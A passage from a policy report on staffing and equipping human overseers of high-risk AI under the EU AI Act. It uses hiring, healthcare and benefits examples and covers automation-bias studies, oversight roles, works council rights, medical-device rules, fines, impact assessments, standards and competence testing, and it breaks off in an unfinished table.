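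The professionals tended to favour women when they had no AI, and the fair system removed that tendency. The generic system shifted choices towards men. The conference paper describes this shift as discrimination against women, while part of the longer report describes it as a smaller gender gap, with a bias against women among male professionals. The generic system also made Italians less likely to be chosen, and the fair system did not stop German professionals from preferring Germans.

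People followed the AI to very different degrees in the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose between equally good candidates and had little other information. The professionals in Europe saw candidates who differed in age, education and interview score. These professionals had also just stated their own preferences and knew what kind of AI they were using. But neither group reliably removed the bias. An employer can't fix this by telling recruiters to trust the tool less, because they may follow their own preferences instead.

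### Is HR experience a qualification?

In the American study, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a significant difference to how far people followed the AI. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of participants' self-reports, and they were not recruited as HR staff. The European professionals did work in HR, but they are not trained to predict how many sums a stranger can do, so their poor results don't show that they are bad at hiring.

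HR experience might even make people less critical of AI. The HR professionals rated the AI as fairer and more accurate than the bankers did, and said they relied on it more. But Gaudeul and colleagues found no link between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it, so an employer will learn little by asking its recruiters whether they trust the tool too much.

In clinical experiments, expertise best protected people from bad advice when they could check the advice against something definite. Recruiters can do this for some questions, such as whether an applicant has a licence, but not for whether she will be a good supervisor. HR experience is therefore weak evidence that someone will notice discrimination by the tool or avoid adding their own, although it is necessary for judging job requirements and knowing employment law.

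Figures on recruiters' own decisions would be better evidence. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers access to such data, along with guidelines on when to override the system. The professionals interviewed for the study also wanted clearer guidance, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. At the logistics company, the analyst could show each recruiter once a year which candidates she had moved up or down the ranking, by group and by reason. The figures could be a basis for discussion, but 60 CVs a year are too few to prove bias.

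### Dividing the job

Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for a system that scores recorded job interviews. Its software transcribes each applicant's answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates their fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these can lower their scores. Three people share the oversight:

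| Overseer | Watches | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in each interview | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently |
| Technician | Technical benchmarks and scores by group over time | Warn the others and stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness problems | Warn the others, stop the scoring and propose a solution |

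The division gives the hiring manager something concrete to check. She can see that the software misheard every fifth word and set aside the 40% score without having to judge whether it is fair. For the CV tool, a screen that shows the extracted information next to the original CV serves the same purpose. A recruiter can see without using statistics that eight years as "Schichtleiter" (shift leader) are missing.

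Even with the template completed, two overseers can still each leave the work to the other. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring at their own discretion, but there is no figure at which either must act. If scores for non-native speakers fall, the technician can send a warning and consider her job done, while the compliance officer waits for more data.

The logistics company could avoid this by giving each step to one person. For example, the analyst must pause the ranking if a group's shortlisting rate over ten vacancies falls below 80% of the other groups' rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The compliance officer alone decides, within five working days, whether to restart it. Recruiters read every CV until then. The threshold only triggers an investigation, because a tool can discriminate even when the rate is above 80%, and there may be a good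 reason for a lower rate.

The hiring manager in the template must also fill the vacancy quickly. Gaube and colleagues note that faults could go undetected when there are many applicants and little time. Someone whose success depends on speed should not be the only person who can call for a slower method.

### Questions for the provider

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff of an Italian bank, turned the Act's requirements for recruitment systems built on language models into 488 questions. They wrote them for providers, but an employer can put many of them to a vendor before buying. These are among the most useful for the logistics company:

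- When two applicants' scores are too close to tell apart statistically, how does the recruiter find out?
- Can overseers correct a misread CV or change the ranking, or only act in exceptional cases?
- If several people review a case, what happens when they disagree?
- Which patterns count as a warning, such as repeated rejection of applicants from one language background, and who receives the alert?
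- If someone stops the system, what happens to the applicants it has already ranked?

The answer to the first question can change how the recruiter works. If the applicants ranked sixth and fifteenth have nearly the same score, a cut-off after the sixth is arbitrary, and she should read all 15 CVs.

A vendor may be unable to answer some of an employer's questions about a hiring tool. Many of these tools run on a language model from another company, which has to give the vendor only fairly general information about it. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. They also point out that explanations generated by such a model may be unreliable, so a fluent paragraph on why an applicant ranked 40th does not prove the real reason. The employer's own data specialist cannot supply information that the vendor never received. The employer can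 still test the tool from outside with paired CVs, and if it finds an unexplained gap, it should not use the tool for ranking.

### Systems that rate current employees

For systems under point 4(b), the best-informed overseer is often the employee's direct manager. If software rates a warehouse worker as slow, her manager may know that she spent the month training new colleagues. But if he also wants to dismiss her, a low score gives him an apparently objective reason, and his oversight protects her very little.

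For dismissals and promotions, the company should have someone outside the reporting line review the case and hear from the employee before the decision. The manager supplies the facts about the work, and the analyst checks whether part-time staff or older workers regularly score lower. Employees can help more than job applicants because they know what they did in the month being rated, but they need to see the data behind the rating to point out what is missing.

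### What a German works council can secure

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. Article 26(7) gives it a right to information, but Germany's Works Constitution Act goes much further:

| What overseers or applicants need | What the works council can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Call in an expert, whom the law treats as necessary when the council has to assess AI (section 80(3)) | It must agree on the details with the employer, and the expert advises the council, not the overseers |
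| Training | Have a say in vocational training, and insist on it when a change at work makes employees' skills insufficient (sections 97 and 98) | A short introduction to the software doesn't count as vocational training |
| Freedom to override | Co-determine the use of technology that can monitor employees (section 87(1), no. 6) | Covers the monitoring, not every aspect of the overseer's job |
| Fair criteria | Approve or reject guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI helped draw them up (section 95) | It can demand guidelines only where there are more than 500 employees |
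| A second look at hiring | See application documents and refuse consent to a hire on certain legal grounds (section 99) | Applies in companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, and not to senior executives |

Section 87 can cover a CV tool even though outside applicants are not employees. German courts apply the section to any technology capable of monitoring staff, and the tool logs which recruiter overrode which ranking and how long she took. The works council can refuse to agree to the logs unless the company promises to use them only for checking the system, not for rating individual recruiters. Such a promise gives recruiters some of the practical freedom that Polish job counsellors lacked. If the council and the company can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

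The council can't use section 87 to obtain everything an overseer needs. A rule that nobody may lose their job over a justified override, or that the analyst may pause the tool without asking a director, probably goes beyond the monitoring of staff. The company can voluntarily agree to such rules in a works agreement, which then binds it. The council also can't appoint the overseers or take over the employer's duty under Article 26(2).

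Section 99 of Germany's Works Constitution Act could help applicants whom nobody reviewed. Labour courts expect the employer to show the works council the documents of rejected applicants as well as those of the person it wants to hire. A council member could pick a few CVs from below the cutoff and ask why the recruiter never opened them. With 60 applications and one week to respond, she will not read them all, and she would need the analyst's totals to notice that a group was disadvantaged.

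A works council represents current employees, who may want vacancies to go to colleagues. Outside applicants have no vote in the council, so its agreement to a ranking tool does not show that the tool treats them fairly.

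## Oversight of AI in healthcare

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's finding can look at the scan again, whereas a recruiter has no similar way to check a prediction. Radiologists also have more professional independence than most caseworkers. But a medical error can kill a patient within hours, and the EU may yet exempt most medical AI from the AI Act's oversight duties.

### Which health AI is high-risk

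AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices before they go on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests, including software that analyses scans or supports clinical decisions.

Annex III covers AI systems that triage emergency patients or sort emergency calls, and those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services. A triage tool can be high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III, because software that assesses a patient's condition is often also a medical device. Its deployer should then expect the obligations to start on the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

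| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Flags bleeding on CT scans | Yes, under Annex I |
| Adjusts insulin doses | Yes, under Annex I |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes, under Annex III and often Annex I |
| Device that its manufacturer may certify itself | Usually not |
| Books appointments or plans theatre time | No |
| Types up a consultation for the doctor to check | Usually not, unless it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment |

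The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI function that only makes a scanner more convenient to use no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients may not need a notified body to assess it, and Annex I does not make the tool high-risk if no such assessment is required.

Tools outside both annexes can still harm patients. If transcription software drops the "no" from "no known allergy to penicillin", a patient could die. Article 26(2) doesn't oblige the hospital to assign an overseer to such software, so the patient depends on the doctor who checks the note.

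### Should medical devices stay under the full rules?

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's two regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. The proposal was meant to solve problems including unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary for the European Parliament's research service. It would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. AI devices would still fall within the Act, but its requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*. The Commission could bring some of the requirements back later, but had not proposed any acts to do so.

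The Digital Omnibus, which a different Commission department had drafted, kept devices in Section A. In March 2026, Parliament voted to move them to Section B in that law too. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Council wanted the AI Act and device law to apply in parallel, and the political agreement of 7 May adopted that position. The amending regulation therefore leaves devices in Section A.

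The Commission's December proposal was a separate procedure and remained under consideration. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that medical devices could drop out of the AI Act as part of the device reform. Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day with a warning about exemptions from the AI Act, so the text seems to keep the move to Section B in some form. The association represents testing companies, some of which certify medical devices, so it has a commercial interest in independent checks. The vote doesn't change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

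Industry's main argument is that companies should not have to prove the same thing twice. Olbrechts (2026) makes this argument on behalf of MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already show under device law that the software is clinically valid, and must monitor its safety after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. He also argues that Section B would preserve human oversight and the other safeguards, which notified bodies would assess as part of the whole device.

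Olbrechts defended Parliament's March position, under which device law would take over the AI requirements. He admitted that for a time neither set of rules might clearly apply, and that some notified bodies lack the skills to assess AI. He therefore wanted the Commission to write specific AI requirements into device law quickly, with clear dates.

Opponents doubt that the replacement would come in time or cover enough. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a brief by three academics for a group that campaigns on patients' access to medicines, points out that nobody has guaranteed the timing or scope of the new requirements. It also argues that device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results across patient groups. The Petrie-Flom Center post adds that the instructions for medical devices typically include little information about automation bias or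 drift, so doctors would have to oversee AI without knowing much about how it fails.

According to the brief, many risks arise when hospital staff use a device. Device law focuses on manufacturers and places no duties on hospitals comparable to those in the AI Act. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, which the brief cites, warns that removing deployers' duties could leave health professionals without the support they need to use AI safely.

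| | Law as it stands | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer designs the device for oversight (Article 14) | From 2 August 2028, unless the Commission relaxes the duty because device law protects people equally well | Only if device law takes over the requirement |
| Hospital assigns suitable overseers (Article 26(2)) | From 2 August 2028 | No direct duty, and no comparable one in EU device law |
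| Emergency triage under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Probably unchanged, though less certain for a tool that is also a device |

Industry has a reasonable case on Article 14, because a notified body that already examines a device's screens and alarms could also examine whether a doctor can overrule the device. The argument doesn't work for Article 26(2), because EU device law has no equivalent duty, so hospitals wouldn't have to meet the same requirement twice. Olbrechts wants the new requirements to reflect the part of the AI Act that includes Article 26, but he would put them in the device-law annex on product requirements, which is an odd place for a rule on how a hospital chooses its staff.

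National law would fill part of the gap. Germany, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to operate medical devices. Such rules cover competence and training, but they don't clearly give a radiologist the authority to have a faulty tool suspended or the time to check it.

### Overseeing a tool that finds bleeding in the brain

Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for a tool that looks for bleeding and other urgent findings on CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspicious areas, gives a probability, moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list and drafts a report. It is less reliable when the patient moved during the scan or has had brain surgery, and harmless calcium deposits can also cause errors.

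The radiologist corrects single readings, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, and a governance committee decides how the hospital may use the tool. Gaube and colleagues describe the competence and authority for overseeing the system as a whole jointly, so the split between the officer and the committee in this table is only one possible arrangement:

| Overseer | Competence | Authority |
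|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Interpreting head scans, knowing the tool's limits and typical errors, and weighing its output against the patient's history under time pressure | Ignore or correct any output, change the order of the list, sign a different report, alert the stroke team or a neurosurgeon |
| Clinical safety officer | Telling a trend from chance, investigating incidents, understanding how the tool's performance can change | See the logs and signed reports, order an audit, have the tool paused |
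| Governance committee | Weighing the risk of using the tool against the risk of working without it | Limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, demand an update from the vendor |

Suppose a hospital does 40 head scans a day and four of them show bleeding. An AI tool flags 90% of the scans with bleeding and 10% of those without it. That makes about seven alerts a day, only half of them correct. A radiologist who doesn't know this could easily treat an alert as near proof of bleeding.

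The tool also misses about 12 cases of bleeding a month. The radiologist may well see the bleeding when she opens the scan, but she may open it an hour later than she otherwise would have because the tool puts flagged scans first. Correcting the tool's reading does not undo that delay, so the hospital should set a maximum waiting time for scans without an alert.

Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner, and the tool starts to flag only 75% of the scans with bleeding. The number of missed cases rises from 12 to 30 a month. If ten radiologists share the work, each sees about three missed cases a month instead of one, and might not find that unusual. The number of alerts won't reveal the problem either, because it only falls from 216 to 198 a month, and it typically varies by about 13 by chance alone.

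The safety officer therefore has to compare the tool's output with the radiologists' signed reports, which makes the increase from 12 to 30 clear. Even this comparison fails if the radiologists trust the tool so much that they miss the same cases. To find these missed cases, a senior radiologist can reread a sample of scans without seeing the tool's output, and the officer can look for patients whose bleeding was discovered only later.

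A committee that meets once a month is too slow when Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend the tool without undue delay. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor, while the committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. At this hospital, the safety officer could call the clinical lead the same day. Once the cause is clear, the committee could allow the tool only for scans from the old scanner.

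The committee also has to make sure that the hospital can work without the tool. If the hospital cut a radiologist from the night shift after buying the tool, suspending it would leave scans unread for hours. The committee would have the authority to stop the tool but could hardly use that authority without harming patients.

Some hospitals send their night scans to an outside company, which may use a different AI system. The company is probably the deployer of that system, with its own duty to assign overseers. The hospital's safety officer won't see how often the company's radiologists override their AI unless the contract gives her those figures.

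### What can a doctor review when a pump never stops dosing?

In an example from the Spanish agency AESIA, a smart insulin pump system proposes the patient's next dose. A doctor checks the dose against the patient's blood values and approves or adjusts it before the patient loads it into the pump. AESIA wants a person to validate each dose because a wrong one could damage the patient's health immediately.

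The automated insulin delivery that Gaube and colleagues describe differs from the agency's invented pump. A sensor continuously measures the patient's glucose, and software automatically adjusts the background insulin supply, often while the patient is asleep. For meals, the patient enters the carbohydrates and decides whether to accept the system's recommended dose.

If an automated insulin pump adjusts the dose every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. A clinic with 200 patients that had to approve every dose would review 57,600 a day, which would take 160 hours even at ten seconds each. Waiting for approval could also be dangerous, because the pump has to reduce the insulin at once when a patient's blood sugar drops at night.

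Case-by-case review can still work for the larger decisions:

| Decision | Who reviews it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Target range and other basic settings | Doctor | Before the patient starts, and at every change |
| Dose for a meal | Patient or carer | Before the pump delivers it |
| Background dose | Nobody reviews each one, but the patient or carer follows trends and alarms | Continuously, with the power to switch to manual |
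| Pattern over weeks | Clinic | Every three months, and after an incident |

So the doctor approves the limits within which the pump may dose, rather than each dose. This is close to the advance limits that Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents. It also serves the agency's purpose of preventing irreversible harm if the limits are tight enough for the patient, since a maximum dose that is safe for an adult could kill a small child.

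A patient who uses an automated insulin pump oversees it in real time, and she doesn't need a medical licence to do so. She needs to read the trend arrows on the screen and compare them with how she feels. If she is sweating and shaking while the screen shows a normal value, she should prick her finger and measure her blood sugar directly. No doctor at the clinic could notice that mismatch. But she may trust the screen more than her symptoms, or be so tired of alarms that she ignores one. At night the alarm has to wake her, or a parent if the patient is a child. Lying on the sensor can also make the reading drop and set off a false alarm.

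People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, so a stop button that cut off the pump's supply would not bring the system to the "safe state" that Article 14(4)(e) requires. A safer design would end the automatic adjustments and return the pump to a fixed background dose that the doctor has set.

The AI Act does not make clear who must assign an overseer for a pump at home. The patient is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The clinic that prescribes and configures the pump may be one. If so, it needs competent staff to check the settings and the data, however well it has trained the patient. If it is not, Article 26(2) does not cover the pump at home, and the patient depends mostly on the manufacturer's design. On a ward, the hospital is clearly the deployer and must make sure that the nurses who oversee the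 pump can do so.

### Is a medical licence enough?

A medical licence is good evidence of general medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that a doctor can oversee a particular AI system. Gaube and colleagues count emergency doctors among the possible users of the CT tool. An emergency doctor might look at the tool's markings at night, before a radiologist has read the scan. Though licensed, she may have little practice in telling a calcium deposit from fresh blood, and so may lack the radiologist's domain expertise for this task.

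Even the radiologist has to learn facts about the tool that her medical training did not cover, for example that half its alerts are false. In the experiments described earlier, wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken an AI course. A hospital that assigns oversight to "any doctor on duty" therefore probably falls short of Article 26(2), unless it has trained those doctors on the system and checked that they know the specialty.

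The clinical safety officer doesn't need a medical licence, and could be a nurse or an engineer who is good at investigating incidents. The officer could have the tool paused but couldn't change a patient's report, because national law usually reserves diagnosis for doctors.

### What professional duties already require

Doctors had duties to check their tools long before the AI Act. Under the World Medical Association's international code of ethics, physicians should take responsibility for their medical decisions and keep their knowledge up to date. In Germany, the Civil Code generally requires treatment to meet the professional standards accepted at the time. A radiologist who signs an AI tool's draft report without looking at the scan would breach her professional duties even without the AI Act.

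These duties also strengthen a doctor's authority. A hospital manager can't normally order a doctor to sign a diagnosis she believes is wrong, whereas an office manager may have much more say over a caseworker's decisions. The protection is weaker for a junior doctor, who may hesitate to contradict a tool that her senior colleague trusts.

Professional duties apply mainly to the individual doctor. They don't oblige the vendor to give her error rates, let her suspend a tool that the whole department uses, or settle how far she should rely on AI. Health Action International warns in a brief that without obligations on hospitals, clinicians lack clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. A radiologist may have to explain herself later whether she dismisses a correct alert or follows a false one. If she expects more trouble for dismissing a correct alert, she will tend to agree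 with the tool.

Article 26(2) would make hospitals responsible for ensuring that doctors who oversee AI have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Patients and doctors would lose this protection if medical devices moved to Section B of Annex I without a replacement for Article 26(2). Doctors would still be responsible for the diagnosis, but hospitals would no longer have an express duty under EU law to equip them to oversee the AI.

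### Practices without technical staff

Article 26(2) has no exemption for small deployers. A dermatologist who works alone and uses a high-risk tool to assess moles is both the deployer and the overseer. She has the authority she needs, since nobody can forbid her to ignore the tool or switch it off. But she has no analyst, and no colleague who might notice that she agrees with the tool too often.

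She also sees too few patients to measure the tool's errors. Suppose she assesses 1,500 moles a year, of which 30 are melanomas, and the tool misses 10% of those, or three. If an update doubles the miss rate, the tool will miss about six. But even at the old rate, it would miss six or more in about one year out of 14, so she can't tell from her own figures whether the rate has changed. Across twenty practices of the same size, misses would rise from about 60 to 120, which could hardly be chance.

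Small practices should therefore pool their results. A professional association, a hospital or a regional network of doctors could employ one analyst for all of them. The practices would have to record errors in the same way and protect patients' data. The manufacturer already collects some performance data from its customers, and a practice can ask for a contract that requires it to report error rates and give prompt warnings. The practice shouldn't rely on the manufacturer alone, because the manufacturer has a commercial interest in good figures.

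The dermatologist can do several useful things without any technical help:

- Before buying, ask which skin types and kinds of mole the manufacturer tested, and how many melanomas the tool missed.
- Judge each mole before looking at the tool's result.
- Note every case in which a biopsy or a later diagnosis proved the tool wrong, with the version of the software.
- Decide in advance what will make her stop using it, such as two missed melanomas with a similar appearance.
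- Keep the phone number of someone at the manufacturer who can answer a clinical question.

The second habit matters most. If she uses the tool only as a second opinion, a melanoma the tool misses will get past her only if she also misjudges it or drops her own suspicion because of the tool's result. If she uses it to decide which moles to examine, she will never see the moles it wrongly clears. A practice that can't get error rates from the manufacturer, or has no time to look at every mole, shouldn't use the tool to rule out cancer.

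## How an organisation shows that its overseers are fit for the task

The deployer decides for itself who is competent to oversee a high-risk AI system, and usually has to justify that decision only when someone asks. Nobody licenses overseers. A notified body that certifies an AI medical device does not assess the radiologist who will use it, and no authority approves a benefits office's choice of caseworkers before they start.

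### Who can ask, and what a breach can cost

The question will normally come from a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products and AI systems comply with EU law. Article 74 of the AI Act assigns some deployers to a more specialised body, so banks generally answer to their financial supervisor and police forces to a data protection authority. The Commission's AI Office has similar powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to draft rules for the Office's procedure, which is not yet settled.

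The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to deployers, lets an authority demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and order an organisation to end a breach. The authority can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, so the benefits office's first inspection might follow a complaint from a family it refused benefits. The office must cooperate with the authority under Article 26(12).

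Equality bodies and other institutions that protect fundamental rights can also get access to documents kept under the Act. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask for a technical test of the system, though the Act does not mention testing the people who oversee it.

How often authorities will check depends on their resources. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has called on the EU and its member states to give these authorities enough money, staff and technical support to oversee the use of AI effectively.

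Under Article 99 as adopted in 2024, breaching Article 26 can cost a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. With invented turnovers, that gives:

| Deployer | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics company with 900 employees and a turnover of €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
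| Dermatologist with a turnover of €400,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Public benefits office | – | Depends on national law |

The last row matters because each member state decides whether, and to what extent, authorities may fine public bodies. In some countries the benefits office might not be fined, but the authority could still order it to appoint better overseers or give them more time.

An authority setting a fine has to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the deployer was negligent and what organisational measures the deployer had taken. An office that trained its caseworkers but overlooked one gap should therefore expect a smaller fine than one that picked its overseers from a staff list. Giving the authority incorrect or misleading information is a separate breach, punishable by a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so backdating a training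 certificate could bring a second fine.

### Records that would serve as evidence

Article 26(2) doesn't require deployers to document anything. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, but the AI Act has no such general rule for deployers. Article 26 does require them to keep the system's automatic logs, but a deployer that can produce only those logs will struggle to convince an inspector that it chose its overseers carefully.

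| Record | What it should contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The overseer's name, her deputy, the system and the start date | Whether she can do the job |
| Role description | Her power to change an amount, hold a file and have the system paused | Whether her manager lets her use it |
| Training record | Topics, software version, date and the result of any test | Whether she catches errors in daily work |
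| Override log | The proposal, the final decision, the reason and the time spent | The errors nobody noticed |
| Staffing record | Reviewers on duty, files per reviewer, absences | Whether they used the time to check |

An inspector learns most by comparing these records with each other. If the roster shows two reviewers on a day when the log shows 400 signed decisions, most files can't have had a proper check, regardless of what is in the role description. If a caseworker approved 60 files in the last ten minutes of a Friday, her training certificate is little evidence that those applicants got a proper review. The comparison can also count in the office's favour, for example when the log shows that staff regularly changed amounts and nobody who did so lost the role.

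The office should write down its reasons when it appoints an overseer. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. A note from January explaining why an overseer needs two years' experience in housing benefit is better evidence than the same explanation written after a complaint in June.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

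Some deployers must describe their oversight to the authority without being asked. Before first using an Annex III system, they must assess under Article 27 how their use could affect people's fundamental rights, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of Annex III systems that score credit (point 5(b)) or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance (point 5(c)). Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

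| Deployer and system | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| Benefits office, eligibility for housing support | Yes |
| Public hospital, emergency triage | Yes |
| Public hospital, CT tool that is high-risk only under Annex I | No |
| Private bank, credit scores for consumers | Yes |
| Private logistics company, ranking of CVs | No |

The Article 27 assessment must cover how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it affects, which harms could follow and what the deployer will do if they occur. Point (e), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, also requires "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures" in line with the instructions for use, but does not expressly require proof that the overseers are competent. "A trained caseworker reviews every proposal" would arguably describe a measure, but would be of little use to an authority. A useful answer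 would state how many reviewers there are, how many minutes they have for each file, who can pause the system and how well the reviewers did when the deployer tested them.

Deployers must update the assessment when any of its elements changes. If the benefits office reports eight reviewers and later cuts them to four, it has to correct the description. An inspector can therefore compare the assessment with the staff roster.

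The duty to make an assessment applies to the first use of a system, so it is not entirely clear whether an office that started using a system in 2026 must make one when the Act starts to apply to older public-sector systems in August 2030. Making one is safer, and in similar cases the office can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the Article 27 assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. The authority receives the results but doesn't have to approve them before the deployer starts using the system. Article 99(4), which sets a €15 million ceiling on fines, lists the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not those in Article 27, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends on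 national law. Some compliance guides, such as Agent Liability EU's *90 day FRIA countdown*, nevertheless apply the €15 million ceiling to this assessment.

The Commission released its draft template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), where point (e) covers the overseers. FRA contributed to the draft, and an explanatory notice sets out who must make an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

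ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027, so people can still argue about how much detail deployers should give on their overseers. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and set 4 December as the deadline for volunteering. These trials could show whether deployers answer point (e) with real information or with a standard paragraph copied from the instructions for use.

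### Standards written for providers

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covered only logging when it went out for comment in May 2026 as Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A deployer looking for a European standard on oversight will still find outdated descriptions of it as a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. These appear in the guide AESIA revised in December 2025 and in VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a February article by a German engineering association that also sells consulting.

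Part 3, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The "pr" marks it as a draft, so the text can still change. It costs at least €105.20, which is a small sum for a software company but an obstacle for a village that wants to know what good oversight involves.

DIN describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and the table of contents reflects this. Much of it concerns what a provider builds or specifies:

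- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state;
- the time within which someone has to react;
- three types of measure, namely review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring;
- limits on how much risk a provider may leave to measures that the deployer carries out.

Its clauses, as DIN lists them, include some on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, training material, overload and the review of oversight assignments. But the only heading about the competence of reviewers is for the two-person check on biometric matches.

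Following a harmonised standard, even a finished one, would not give a deployer a legal presumption of compliance with Article 26(2), because that presumption covers the requirements for the system in Articles 8 to 15.

The standard could still help the office when it buys a system. The office can ask the vendor for the training material and the results of the automation bias tests, including who took part. Tests on the vendor's own engineers would be weak evidence of how tired caseworkers with a backlog would perform. VDE also expected the instructions for use to state what competence the deployer's overseers need. If the final standard keeps that idea, these requirements will have some force, because the office must follow the instructions. Vendors would then have a reason to set the requirements high, since they could blame a missed error on an overseer who didn't meet them. The office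 should therefore read them before it signs the contract.

International standards on logging are further along than those on human oversight. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the logs an AI system keeps, had reached the final draft stage by June. This standard should make override logs easier to obtain. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the German edition of another international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, and was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Its title indicates that it offers guidance rather than requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a European draft, sets out what AI ethicists must know, but it does not cover overseers.

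### Checklists and tests

For now, an organisation has to choose its own way of checking its overseers. Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods. At one end is a checklist derived from Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer knows about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether her training was adequate and whether there is a stop button. At the other end is a test of whether she catches bad outputs and overrides them correctly.

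A checklist is easy to use, and an auditor can apply the same one in fifty offices. But an overseer can meet every item and still miss most errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, for example, would have passed the item on training. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items forever, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length, without learning whether the oversight works.

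*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators can see only procedures such as appointments and training, which are a poor proxy for the ability to oversee a system. The paper cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Checking the clinicians' certificates would not have revealed those errors. But the researchers could measure them by using cases with known answers, so the ability is at least partly observable, and a deployer can run the same kind of test on a smaller scale.

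Designing such a test and interpreting the results takes expertise that many small deployers can't afford. The test may also need repeating after an update or a change of staff, and nobody has settled how often. Judgements of fairness remain hard to test because there is no agreed right answer.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but an office with ineffective overseers might still tick every item, and the clear result would mean no test followed. It makes more sense to choose the method according to the possible harm. A benefits office could use a checklist alone for a system that sorts incoming letters, and test the caseworkers who review refusals.

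### What 40 out of 50 tells the office

Suppose the office gives a caseworker 200 closed files, 50 of them with a planted error, as in the exercise described earlier for training. She catches 40, a score of 80%. With another 50 errors of the same kind she might catch 36 or 43, so the office needs to know how far the score could be from her true rate. For a share *p* out of *n* errors, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

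(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 40 out of 50 it gives about 67% to 89%. She may miss one error in nine or one in three. The table shows how the range changes with the size of the test, if one file in four contains an error and each file takes six minutes:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
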